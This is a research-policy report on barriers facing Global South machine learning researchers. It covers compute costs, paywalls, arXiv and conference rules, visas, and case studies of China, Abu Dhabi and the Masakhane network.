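Foreign funding can affect what researchers are free to do. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects that tested AI systems for African languages or conditions. In some, Africans supplied data or translations for tests that others had designed. In others, Africans designed the tests but relied on outsiders for compute or access to models, and these projects were at most partly independent. The sample is small and includes only well-documented projects. Still, this reliance is a risk because a company that provides free credits can withdraw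 them, perhaps just before a new model needs testing.

Recent aid cuts make this dependence riskier. The United States closed its development agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. Machine learning was never a large part of either aid budget, so the direct losses may be small. The indirect losses could be greater if African universities have to replace lost health research funding with their own money.

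Hardware has become more expensive at the same time. GSMA attributes the rising price of GPUs to growing demand and limited supply, and notes that countries such as Ethiopia add high import taxes. In 2026 a shortage of memory chips raised the price of ordinary computers too. The market researcher IDC links the shortage to orders from AI data centres. A university that won a fixed grant in 2024 and spent two years on procurement may be able to afford fewer machines than it planned.

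### What public compute schemes have delivered

Governments and donors often announce compute schemes by the number of chips they plan to install. Researchers benefit only when they can use those chips, so GPU-hours are a better measure of success.

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission pays part of the cost when researchers and startups rent GPUs from private suppliers, instead of building its own data centres. By late 2025 the government reported that more than 38,000 GPUs were available, at an average of about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. At that price, $3,000 buys about 4,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1,500 at $2 an hour. India is the clearest example of a lower-middle-income country reducing the cost of compute, but the number of available GPUs doesn't show how many hours went to university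 researchers.

African schemes have delivered much less so far:

| Scheme | Plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development (UNDP and Italy) | Compute and partnerships for African innovators | 1.5 million GPU-hours by June 2026 |
| African Compute Initiative (Britain and Canada) | GPU cluster for university research | Project announced in March 2026; cluster still at the planning stage at its first workshop |
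| Cassava Technologies (private) | 12,000 GPUs | 3,000 running by mid-2026, all reserved for businesses |

The AI Hub's hours are about half what DeepSeek used for one model. The programme reports more than 1,000 "innovators engaged". If all of them got a share, the average would be no more than 1,500 hours each, about the same as a Nigerian grant. The programme published these figures itself, and doesn't say how many of the hours people used or how many recipients were researchers.

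The African Compute Initiative could do more for academics. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes its planned cluster as the largest of its kind at an African university. IDRC also wants the initiative to offer cloud computing and study what African researchers need. The university reports that participants at the project's first workshop were still discussing what kind of cluster to build, and stressed that it would also need storage, technical support and training.

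Tsado and Miller (2025) warn in *Africa's AI moment* that new data centres in Africa could also stand idle without affordable GPUs, reliable power, useful datasets and enough customers. A continent short of compute could still have too little demand for it, because researchers who can't afford $2 an hour won't buy it. Subsidies for users, as in India, address this more directly than subsidies for buildings.

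Electricity is another constraint. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate that the GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B used about 21.5 gigawatt-hours. Academic clusters need far less, but even a small one can fail if the power keeps going out. Korir and colleagues therefore recommend a few well-run regional centres for heavy work, with smaller machines elsewhere for training and preparation.

### Open-weight models and cheaper research

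Researchers may need less compute if they start from an open-weight model, which has already been trained and whose parameters anyone can download. A team in Nairobi can adapt such a model to Swahili with a few hundred GPU-hours and study its inner workings in a way that paid access to a closed model doesn't allow. Renting eight H100s to run a compressed Llama 3.1 405B would cost $16 an hour, so a $3,000 grant would pay for more than a week of continuous use.

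Smaller models are also improving. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from an American nonprofit, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its training data were carefully selected. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 64 gigabytes, so they fit on one H100. Training has also become more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh as many GPU-hours to train as Llama 3.1 405B, which Bakhtiarifard and colleagues consider a comparable model.

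Some important topics need little compute, including theory, new datasets and tests of existing models. African Business' *Strengthening Africa's AI Foundations* (2025) describes the World Bank's case for small AI systems designed for local needs. Korir and colleagues likewise see better near-term prospects for Africa in adapting and testing models than in training the largest ones. Chesterman and Loy's *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that free or cheap AI tools now help researchers with coding and statistics that once required a well-staffed laboratory. It adds that these tools work best in English and depend on reliable internet and electricity.

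This can only go so far, partly because people often use models more when they become cheaper. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cite an estimate of about 800 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) for an 80-token answer. A tenfold increase in tokens cancels out a 90 per cent fall in the cost of each one. As models get cheaper, reviewers can also come to expect tests on several large models instead of one small one.

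Open-weight models also leave the most basic choices to their developers, mostly companies in rich countries and China. A Kenyan team can fine-tune a model that learned very little Swahili, but it can't afford to retrain the model from scratch on better data. Research on how models learn during training is harder still, because most developers release only the final parameters. OLMo's developers are unusual in also publishing its training data and code.

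Open models don't seem to have been enough to close the gap. Good ones have been available since 2023, yet the share of NeurIPS papers from low-income and lower-middle-income countries was still about one per cent in 2025. The share might have fallen without open models, so they may still have had an effect. Lack of compute may also not be the main obstacle. Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that social and institutional barriers to using AI for science often matter more than technical ones, such as unequal access to computers. That would fit the staffing and procurement problems in the African survey.

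### Research with unreleased models

Open-weight models can't help with research that depends on systems nobody outside a company can use. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by a model it had not released, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

No research grant could have bought access to that model. If companies make similar progress in machine learning with private systems, university researchers will be at a disadvantage even in rich countries. The results can still spread widely. About 45 per cent of the OpenAI papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, so a mathematician in Dakar can verify and build on those results without access to the model.

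## Evidence on access to papers, journals and conferences

Most of the central papers in machine learning are free to read, so paywalls are a smaller obstacle than in most sciences, although people who apply machine learning to medicine and other fields still run into them. The leading conferences charge no publication fee. Publishing is getting harder for newcomers in some ways, because arXiv and ICLR both announced rules in 2026 that favor authors with established colleagues. A trip to a conference in Europe can cost a Nigerian student about as much as a government research grant. Holding conferences in Africa and Latin America has not visibly changed who writes the papers.

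### Reading the literature

*Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 376 researchers in 76 countries, 160 of them in the Global South as UNCTAD defines it. The sample covers all disciplines.

| | Global North (%) | Global South (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Institution subscribes to Elsevier | 83 | 62 |
| Institution subscribes to Springer Nature | 81 | 54 |
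| Often met papers they couldn't open | 27 | 48 |
| Got replies to most emailed requests for papers | 44 | 26 |
| Got the data in most requests for data | 34 | 15 |
| Changed a student's thesis topic because of paywalls | 2 | 9 |

"Often" means at least six times in the past year, and the two rows on requests cover only people who had tried asking.

People annoyed by paywalls may have been more likely to answer such a survey. But before asking about access, Ibrahim and colleagues asked respondents to name their biggest difficulties in getting research materials, and 34 per cent in the South mentioned paywalls, compared with 21 per cent in the North.

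Nearly half of Southern researchers get around the problem by using Sci-Hub, a website that distributes pirated papers, and a similar share ask colleagues at other institutions. Others give up, like a Nigerian doctoral student who changed research topic because their university had no subscriptions and authors didn't answer their emails. Access can also get worse suddenly, as in Argentina, where respondents said the government had withdrawn national journal subscriptions.

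Access to papers has a modest effect on what people cite. In OpenAlex, paywalled articles make up 61 per cent of references in papers from the South and 66 per cent in papers from the North. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that papers from Central Asia would gain about half a citation each if their authors had the same access as North Americans. That estimate is based on correlations, and better-funded researchers may write more-cited papers for reasons other than access.

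### Asking authors for papers and data

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they posed as PhD students and emailed published researchers. In one, they sent 18,000 requests for paywalled articles. They randomly varied whether the student was German, Nigerian or Pakistani, how highly the student's university ranked, and whether the student wanted the article for a journal paper or a class project.

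In the other, they sent 16,000 requests for datasets that authors had promised to share on request. This time they varied the student's identity (English or South African) separately from the university's country, and also varied the university's rank and the purpose of the request.

| Request | Sender | Reply rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Article | German | 14.8 |
| Article | Nigerian | 11.4 |
| Article | Pakistani | 10.8 |
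| Data | English student | 14.7 |
| Data | South African student | 12.1 |
| Data | University in England | 14.4 |
| Data | University in South Africa | 12.5 |
| Data | University ranked 150–155 | 14.5 |
| Data | University ranked 1001–1200 | 12.4 |

After allowing for differences between recipients, the odds of a reply to an article request were 32 per cent lower for the Nigerian student and 37 per cent lower for the Pakistani student than for the German one. The university's rank made no clear difference. For data requests, the odds were 22 per cent lower for the South African student than for the English one, 20 per cent lower if the university was South African rather than English, and 16 per cent lower if it was low-ranked. If these effects multiply, a South African student at a low-ranked South African university has about half the odds of an English student at a higher-ranked English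 one. The purpose of the request didn't matter in either experiment.

The article experiment can't separate the effects of race and nationality, because the name and the country of origin changed together. Recipients may have been prejudiced against Black people, suspicious of emails from Nigeria, or both. The data experiment better separates the effects of the student and the university, but not those of race and nationality.

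The low reply rate is a bigger problem than the gap in replies between the two students. About 89 per cent of people who answered an article request sent the article, but so few answered that the Nigerian student needed about ten requests to get one paper and the German student about eight. Ending discrimination would help, but emailing authors would still be a poor substitute for a library.

### Language models as gatekeepers

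Some researchers may soon let AI assistants answer such emails. AlDahoul and colleagues asked five language models to play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot that presented one request at a time, every model approved every request, whatever the requester's country.

They then tested the models for preferences by making them choose between one requester from the North and one from the South. They used 2,560 pairs of countries, four levels of academic seniority and both orders of presentation. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often each model would choose the Southern requester if the two countries had the same GDP per person.

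| Model | Chose the South (%) | At equal income (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 11–13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15 | 11–13 |

The three large models mostly favored poorer countries rather than the South as such. They chose Ethiopia and Rwanda almost every time but seldom chose Qatar, which the study also lists in the South. The two small models favored the North even when incomes were equal. The small models matter because people can run them on a laptop or phone, which makes them natural choices for a private email assistant.

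Seniority also affected the choice. When four people of different rank competed, GPT-4o picked the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, while Claude usually gave the professor's CV to a tenured professor. Some choices were partly arbitrary. In 75 per cent of the North–South comparisons, Llama picked whichever requester came first.

Forcing a choice exaggerates the practical importance of these preferences, because a professor can send the same PDF to everyone who asks. The pilot is closer to real life. Human authors answered roughly one request in ten, so an assistant that approved every request would greatly improve access for Southern researchers, even if it had a regional preference when forced to choose. This depends on authors letting their assistants send papers without asking them first.

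### How much paywalls matter in machine learning

The survey and the experiments cover all of science, but machine learning is unusually open. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR put their papers online for free, and most authors also post them on arXiv. A student in Kathmandu with a decent internet connection can read almost all the important work on neural networks without a subscription.

By contrast, an applied researcher who uses machine learning to diagnose malaria needs medical journals as well as conference papers, and may need patient data that can't be made public. Africa's machine learning output includes a lot of health research, so paywalls probably affect African researchers more than the field's openness suggests.

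Data can be harder to replace than papers. Ibrahim and colleagues classified four million passages in which one paper cites another, and found that the odds that a citation was for reusing data were 46 per cent lower when the data were available only on request. The reduction was somewhat larger when the citing authors worked in the South. Public datasets avoid this problem, which is one reason research on standard benchmarks is easier to join than research on hospital records.

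### Writing in English

Almost all influential machine learning papers are in English, and arXiv now requires an English version of every new submission. Physics Today reports that arXiv receives an average of 24,000 submissions a month and that about 1 per cent were in other languages, so the rule directly affects perhaps 240 papers a month. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the magazine that moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read and that English papers reach more people.

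Authors don't have to pay a translator, because arXiv accepts automated translations that are faithful to the original, according to Slator, a news site on the language industry. Idrissi, who calls the rule a soft ban on publishing in other languages, objects that this is too casual about translation quality. The authors who most need a machine translation are the least able to check it, and a mistranslated claim could embarrass them or mislead readers.

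The time it takes to write and revise in a second language is the larger burden for most researchers. AI tools very probably reduce this time, but the evidence on how much is weak. Contaldi (2026) cites a study in which scientists who started drafting with language models posted 24 to 89 per cent more preprints, depending on their field and background.

Critics have challenged how that study dated each author's first use of AI, which was the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Someone who posts five papers in a month has five chances of being flagged, so the estimated starting date tends to fall in a productive period. The same method found an increase in papers even with placebo starting dates. An increase also wouldn't show that authors saved time on English, since the tools help with coding and analysis too.

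AI tools may help most with grammar, which is only part of the difficulty. An author still has to follow the field's conventions, answer reviewers persuasively and, if the research is on a language other than English, explain why that language is worth studying.

### Publication fees and waivers

Anyone can read a paper in an open-access journal, but its author often has to pay an article processing charge. *Nature Machine Intelligence*, one of the best-known AI journals, charges more than $10,000 for open access, over three times the value of a Nigerian government research grant.

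A dean at a South African university told Ibrahim and colleagues that publishing an open-access paper in a journal like *Nature* cost about 40,000 rand (a little over $2,000), while the government subsidy for a published paper was 18,000 rand. The university would lose 22,000 rand on each paper, and the dean had decided not to publish. *Nature* itself charges several times the 40,000 rand quoted, so the dean was probably thinking of a cheaper journal.

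Publishers commonly waive the fee for authors in low-income countries and reduce it for those in lower-middle-income ones. South Africa and Brazil are upper-middle-income, so their researchers usually get no automatic discount. If a publisher ties discounts to the World Bank's income groups, researchers in Viet Nam and the other countries that moved up in July 2026 could lose theirs, even though their universities had no more money than before.

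Waivers often exclude hybrid journals, which are subscription journals that offer open access for a fee. Authors can usually publish in these journals for free if the paper stays behind the paywall. Ibrahim and colleagues note that most publishers let authors post a copy elsewhere after six months to a year, but that many researchers don't know this.

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* are well regarded and charge neither authors nor readers. Publishing in them can also lead to a conference presentation. The journal track that NeurIPS (2026) announced has 88 papers, 64 from *Transactions*, 16 from the *Journal* and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. Fees are therefore a minor obstacle for researchers who develop new methods, but a serious one for those whose field expects publication in a medical or general science journal.

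### Posting on arXiv

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. A team of ten could post 20 papers a month, compared with two for a researcher working alone. But few people write more than two good machine learning papers a month, so the limit probably does little harm to ordinary researchers in any country.

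The limit on each submitter hasn't reduced total submissions either. They reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Contaldi's analysis suggests this is because the number of authors is growing, which the limit doesn't prevent. In mathematics, where submissions roughly doubled in a year, a larger number of authors accounted for about two thirds of the increase. These totals don't show where submitters live, so it's unclear from them whether the limit affects some countries more than others.

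An earlier change to arXiv's endorsement rules probably matters more for the Global South. New authors need an endorsement, and in most fields a university email address used to be enough to get one automatically. On 21 January 2026, arXiv began to require a previous paper in the same section as well, so anyone without one must find an established author to endorse them. Mathematics had adopted the rule six weeks earlier.

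*The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (Wang, 2026) compares the number of first-time submitters relative to all submissions before and after the change, in each of 143 subject categories. This ratio fell by about 13 per cent overall and by 21 per cent in computer science.

AI agents could explain part of this decline. Contaldi finds that arXiv submissions as a whole began to grow faster around the same time, between December 2025 and February 2026, after the release of agents that could do much of the work on a paper. If established authors wrote most of the extra papers, the share of newcomers would have fallen even without the new rule. But computer science submissions were only 5.5 per cent above their earlier trend, which could explain only about a quarter of the decline in that field. Wang also finds a drop of about 20 per cent in computer science at the date of the rule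 change, which fits the new rule much better than a gradual spread of AI tools.

Wang argues that the rule does most harm in fields where researchers have few co-authors. Economics fits this pattern, with a fall of almost half, but the fall in mathematics was only about 6 per cent, even though it has the fewest co-authors per researcher of the seven fields compared.

The argument may still apply to countries, although Wang's data don't include them. A student at Stanford can get an arXiv endorsement from someone in their department, but students in departments where nobody has posted on arXiv must persuade a stranger. The email experiments suggest that strangers are less likely to answer a student from Nigeria or Pakistan. Arranging endorsements through regional groups such as Masakhane could therefore help at very little cost.

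### Limits on conference submissions

Conferences are also trying to slow the growth in submissions. NeurIPS received 30,709 in 2026, up 42 per cent in a year. For its 2027 conference, ICLR will cap each author at 20 papers, which affects almost nobody. It will also limit authors who have never published at a major venue to one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors.

Suppose a supervisor in Kampala has five students with a paper each, and nobody in the group has published at a major venue. The supervisor could co-author only one of the five submissions. If a colleague in London who qualified as a reviewer joined all five papers, the group could submit them all. The rule therefore gives isolated groups a reason to add a well-connected foreign partner, who might give useful advice or might only be listed as an author.

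Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated the effect. Their model gives each paper a quality score and adds random error to each review. They set the variance of that error at 2.45 times the variance of quality, so two sets of three reviews have a correlation of

1 / (1 + 2.45/3) ≈ 0.55

This matches an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers.

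In the simulation, the rule blocks only 3.6 per cent of submissions, but the newest authors, who make up 29 per cent of all authors, lead 76 per cent of the blocked papers. The blocked papers are about as good as the others, because a past acceptance depends heavily on luck and is a weak indicator of ability. The model uses a simplified version of the rule and does not include countries. But countries with few past papers at major venues must have a larger share of authors without the credential, so the rule will very probably burden them more.

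Luck also puts small research communities at a disadvantage, even when the rules are the same for everyone. In the same model, a paper that ranks in the top 25 per cent but outside the top 10 per cent has a 51 per cent chance of acceptance. A group that submits one such paper has a 49 per cent chance of having nothing accepted that year, compared with 3 per cent for a group that submits five, if each decision is independent.

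### Sanctions

In March 2026, NeurIPS announced a rule that would have barred papers from researchers at any organization under US sanctions, as Baptista reported for Reuters. The previous rule covered a narrower list. The new one included dozens of Chinese organizations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China (2026). Two large Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott and withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend.

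NeurIPS reversed the rule after four days. In its apology, NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The Transmitter reports that the policy now links to a US Treasury page that lists sanctioned people and companies.

The conference withdrew the rule before its submission deadline, and total submissions still grew strongly that year. Some Chinese researchers may have stayed away, but confirming that would require a count of submissions by country. The Wire China reports that the dispute continued after the reversal and that some Chinese scientists declined to help oversee reviewing. Researchers at organizations on the narrower list remain excluded, but sanctions don't shut out whole countries. Iran, for example, had six first authors at NeurIPS 2025.

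### The cost of attending

Conferences usually expect at least one author of an accepted paper to register, and authors who attend in person can meet possible co-authors and employers. The table shows the estimated cost for a student from Lagos to attend a conference in Paris, based on assumed round prices.

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Student registration | $500 |
| Return flight | $1,000 |
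| Six nights' accommodation | $900 |
| Meals and local transport | $250 |
| Visa, service fee and insurance | $200 |
| **Total** | **$2,850** |

This would use up 95 per cent of a $3,000 Nigerian research grant. A student living in Paris would pay little more than the registration fee. Conferences offer some travel grants and free registrations, but students who can't pay up front may be unable to use a grant that reimburses them later.

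Visas also create a timing problem. For the Paris site of its 2026 conference, NeurIPS tells people who need a visa to buy a registration before they request an invitation letter and apply. It warns that authors who wait to hear whether a workshop has accepted their paper will very likely not get a visa decision in time. Workshop authors who need a visa therefore have to spend money on a trip they may have no reason to make. NeurIPS gives people who apply early more time to cancel, which limits what they lose on registration, but they don't get the visa fee back.

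Canada refused visas to a number of African researchers who were due to attend NeurIPS in Montreal in 2018 and in Vancouver in 2019. These cases show that visas are a barrier to attending conferences, but calculating a refusal rate would also require the total number of applicants. Measuring the barrier's full effect would require counting researchers who withdrew or never applied.

### Moving the conferences

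One response is to hold conferences in countries that are easier for Southern researchers to enter. ICLR planned to meet in Addis Ababa in 2020, but the pandemic forced it online. It met in Kigali in 2023 and in Rio de Janeiro in 2026. Rwanda issues visas on arrival to visitors from every country, so meeting in Kigali removed the main visa problem for African researchers. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025.

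The authorship data show no clear effect so far. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries had about one per cent of ICLR papers in 2026, little more than in 2018. Neither Rwanda nor Mexico had a first author at NeurIPS 2025. But these figures are a weak test. NeurIPS announced the Mexico City site after the paper deadline, so the choice of site couldn't have affected who submitted. Any gains for Brazil from the Rio conference would appear only in later years, and would be hard to see in the total for upper-middle-income countries, which China dominates.

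A nearby conference should first change who attends. A student from Kampala who goes to a conference in Kigali might meet a future supervisor or co-author, and a paper could follow two or three years later. Organizers could measure both effects by comparing attendance by country across years and checking whether first-time attendees from the region later published more than similar researchers who did not attend.

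A single visit may also be too brief to have much effect. NeurIPS meets in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in 2026, and describes fair access for participants worldwide as its primary goal (NeurIPS, 2026). The three sites shorten many journeys, but all are in high-income countries, and a researcher from Mexico City who could attend at home in 2025 will have to travel abroad in 2026.

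## Cases of countries and communities that gained ground

China is the only large developing country that has become a leader in machine learning research. Its research spending grew enormously during its rise, but researchers have tested only two of the likely causes against a comparison group: programmes that brought scientists home, and a national ranking of conferences. Abu Dhabi built a prominent research university in about six years, at a cost few countries could afford. Volunteers in the Masakhane network have produced well-cited datasets for African languages, although Africa gets little credit for them when papers are counted by country.

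### Money and universities in China

In 2015, upper-middle-income countries, including China, together had 3 per cent of NeurIPS papers. In 2025, researchers in China were first authors of 37 per cent of the conference's papers.

China's spending on research and development began to rise long before that. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) reports that it grew from $5.2 billion in 1995 to $178 billion in 2013, while the country's yearly papers in Web of Science rose from 13,134 to 232,070. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, puts growth in spending since 2004 at more than 12 per cent a year after inflation, which is over three times the American rate and enough to double spending about every six years.

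China's R&D spending roughly matched that of the United States in 2024 after adjusting for local prices, at about $1 trillion each (OECD, 2026). At market exchange rates, China spent half as much as the United States, up from 8 per cent as much in 2004. The adjusted figure is a better guide to how many researchers the money can hire, and the market-rate figure to how many imported chips it can buy.

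China's government gave most of its support to a few universities, through Project 211 from 1995 and Project 985 from 1998. Quan and colleagues show that average yearly budgets at these universities rose from $24 million in 2002 to $113 million in 2015, about 12 times the average at other universities. The five mainland universities with the most authorships at NeurIPS 2025 all belong to Project 985. The money may have helped them, but the government chose universities that were already among the best, so they might have led anyway.

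China began expanding university places in 1999. Yearly admissions rose from about 1.1 million in 1998 to about 6 million in 2008, early enough for many of those students to have finished doctorates before China's rise at the leading conferences. Mass higher education is not enough on its own, though. India also has more than 40 million students in higher education, but it had 28 first authors at NeurIPS 2025, compared with China's 2,152.

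### Scientists who came home

China has run programmes to attract scientists from abroad since 1994, according to *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019). The best studied is the Young Thousand Talents programme, for scientists under 40. It offered a bonus of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and a possible research grant of up to 3 million yuan. From 2011 to 2017 it selected 3,589 people, of whom about 3,100 took up their posts.

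Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* summarizes a study by Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), who matched returnees with similar scientists who had stayed at universities abroad. *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) also used matching, but it compared changes in output before and after each recruit's move and examined the recruits' new colleagues too. An earlier version with the same title (Draca, Ash and colleagues, 2021) reached very different results. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* covers a broader study by Ru and colleagues (2026) of all returning scientists, whether or not they came through a programme.

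| Study | Returnees' own work | Local colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shi, Liu and Wang | 27% more papers than peers abroad | Not studied |
| Draca and colleagues | Large increase in output | About 2% less output |
| Ash and colleagues | No net change over six years | About 0.6 more papers each in the long run |
| Ru and colleagues | Better than peers in the US in chemistry, worse in life sciences | Citation score 15% higher three years after a first joint paper |

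The estimates in the middle two rows come from the same team, seven months apart. Neither estimate is firm, because a change of data or method can reverse both results.

Shi, Liu and Wang found that returnees published 2.4 times as many papers as their peers in the last author position, which usually belongs to the head of the laboratory. Funding and team size explain part of this difference, and the figure fell to 1.4 after the researchers allowed for them. The programme also failed to attract the very best candidates. Those who turned it down had published more, and 89 per cent already had faculty jobs abroad, compared with 14 per cent of those who accepted.

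None of these studies isolates machine learning, and Ru and colleagues' main data don't include computer science. In machine learning, few established researchers seem to have returned. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organizations and had papers at NeurIPS 2019. KrASIA reports that by 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had gone back to China. Most of China's new authors, therefore, had probably never left or had come home early in their careers.

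The staff of DeepSeek fit that explanation. The company's seven main papers have 356 authors, and the Hoover Institution found affiliations for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Even if all 85 authors without known affiliations had spent time abroad, the share would still be 41 per cent. But DeepSeek is one unusually successful company, and its staff may not be typical.

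Chinese technology companies gave researchers a reason to stay in China. These companies grew in a large home market that was mostly closed to Google and Facebook, and some now do leading research. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the best papers at NeurIPS 2025. The companies' effect is hard to separate from that of the universities that trained their staff, because both grew at the same time.

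### Cash rewards and conference rankings

Around 1990, Nanjing University's physics department began paying researchers $25 for each paper they published. Other universities copied the practice. Quan and colleagues collected 168 policy documents from 100 universities and found rewards of $30 to $165,000 for a single paper, depending on the journal.

These rewards are a poor explanation for China's success at machine learning conferences, because they were given for papers in Web of Science journals. They may also have encouraged fraud. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China’s Research Evaluation Reform*, report that China accounted for 24 per cent of the world's retracted papers in 2020, but they don't show that the rewards caused this.

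In February 2020 China's government ordered institutions to stop paying the bonuses. Some researchers feared that this would make China less competitive, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). But China published a record 590,649 Web of Science papers that year. The money may still have mattered, because many of those papers were already under way, and Shu and colleagues found that some universities replaced cash with points that staff could convert into salary.

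The evidence on conference rankings is better. In the early 2010s, the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional association, published a list that put the top conferences in class A and others in classes B and C. In *The impact of conference ranking systems in computer science*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2018) used 728,425 papers from 521 conferences to estimate how many more papers China published at a listed conference than at an unlisted one, after allowing for differences such as size, location and citations.

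| CCF class | Extra Chinese papers, 2010–2012 (%) | Extra Chinese papers, 2014–2016 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 155 | 341 |
| B | 161 | 241 |
| C | 168 | 185 |

Chinese researchers showed almost no preference among the list's three classes before it spread, but clearly favored the higher ones afterwards. Li and colleagues found no such change for the United States, Germany, India or Australia.

Chinese researchers had also tended to favor conferences with high grades on CORE, an Australian list, but that tendency disappeared after 2013. The two lists agree on most top conferences but differ a good deal lower down. Better research could have produced the same pattern, since stronger papers get into stronger conferences, but if that had been the only change, the preference for CORE's higher grades should have survived.

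The list therefore very probably changed where Chinese researchers sent their work, though not how good the work was. It still matters because, according to *ACM TORS enters the Chinese CCF ranking* (2026), some universities and funders score papers by CCF class. Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Journals* that research policy in China and other Asian countries has become more open to recognizing top conferences over the past decade.

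The causes with the best evidence may not be the most important. Economists can compare scientists who returned to China with those who didn't, but they can't observe what would have happened if China had kept its research budget at the 1995 level. Without the increase, the country probably could not have supported tens of thousands of machine learning researchers.

### A new university in Abu Dhabi

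Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in 2019 with no existing department to build on. The university hired established professors from abroad, including a president from Carnegie Mellon, and gave its graduate students full scholarships. By 2025, Praas and colleagues listed it among the institutions outside China and the United States that stood out at NeurIPS, along with South Korea's KAIST and Singapore's two leading universities. The United Arab Emirates had as many first authors at the conference as India.

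Some of this gain comes from researchers moving between countries. If a professor who publishes five conference papers a year moves from Pittsburgh to Abu Dhabi, the Emirates gain five papers a year and the United States loses five, but the world total stays the same. Rankings can exaggerate the effect. CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments, credits a professor's past papers to their current employer, so a university can climb simply by hiring. Measuring what MBZUAI has added would require comparing its recruits with similar researchers who stayed where they were, as Shi, Liu and Wang did for China.

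MBZUAI shows how quickly an institution can rise, but its model is too expensive for poorer countries to copy in full. Professors who could work in California expect international salaries, and GPUs cost at least as much in Nairobi as in Abu Dhabi, while income per person in the Emirates is more than 20 times Kenya's. A poorer country could more realistically copy parts of the model, such as full doctoral scholarships or a few well-supported posts for returning emigrants. Ash and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Fry, which found that scientists who returned to Africa from the United States raised the publication output of colleagues who had never left. That study was not about machine learning, but it is more relevant to countries like Ghana or Senegal than MBZUAI's example is.

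### Masakhane's volunteers

Masakhane (roughly "we build together" in isiZulu) is a network of volunteers who have worked on African languages since 2019. They had little existing research to build on. Rungta and colleagues found that most of the countries with the greatest variety of languages had published few papers on language processing. Nigeria alone has more than 500 languages.

The group's first large project was machine translation. Members shared a program that anyone could run on Google Colab's free GPUs to train a translation model for their own language. They contributed texts and test results, and native speakers judged some of the translations. The resulting paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), has more than 40 authors, some without formal training in the field, and gives results for over 30 languages. It won a Wikimedia Foundation research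 award in 2021.

Masakhane then produced MasakhaNER, a dataset for training models to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. The first version covered 10 African languages, and the second covered 20. The translation paper and the first MasakhaNER paper each have hundreds of citations. The median for American papers is six in Rungta and colleagues' count, though that count is narrower.

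Good organization explains only part of Masakhane's success. Nearly everyone who works on a language later cites its first usable dataset, and interest in multilingual models was growing quickly at the time. Masakhane also had grants, and members at well-equipped universities and companies abroad.

Masakhane's success is hard to see in national statistics because some of its members work abroad. MasakhaNER's first author was a Nigerian doctoral student in Germany, so a first-author count credits the paper to Germany. Fractional counting helps little, because each African country gets only a small fraction of the credit for a paper with dozens of authors. Masakhane has greatly increased research on African languages, but it could keep doing so for years without much effect on Africa's share of papers.

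### Summer schools and shared datasets

The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual summer school that began in South Africa in 2017, has since met in countries including Kenya, Tunisia, Ghana, Senegal and Rwanda. It teaches machine learning and introduces African researchers to one another. Chan and colleagues judged in 2021 that the Indaba and similar groups were too young for anyone to measure their effect on the supply of researchers.

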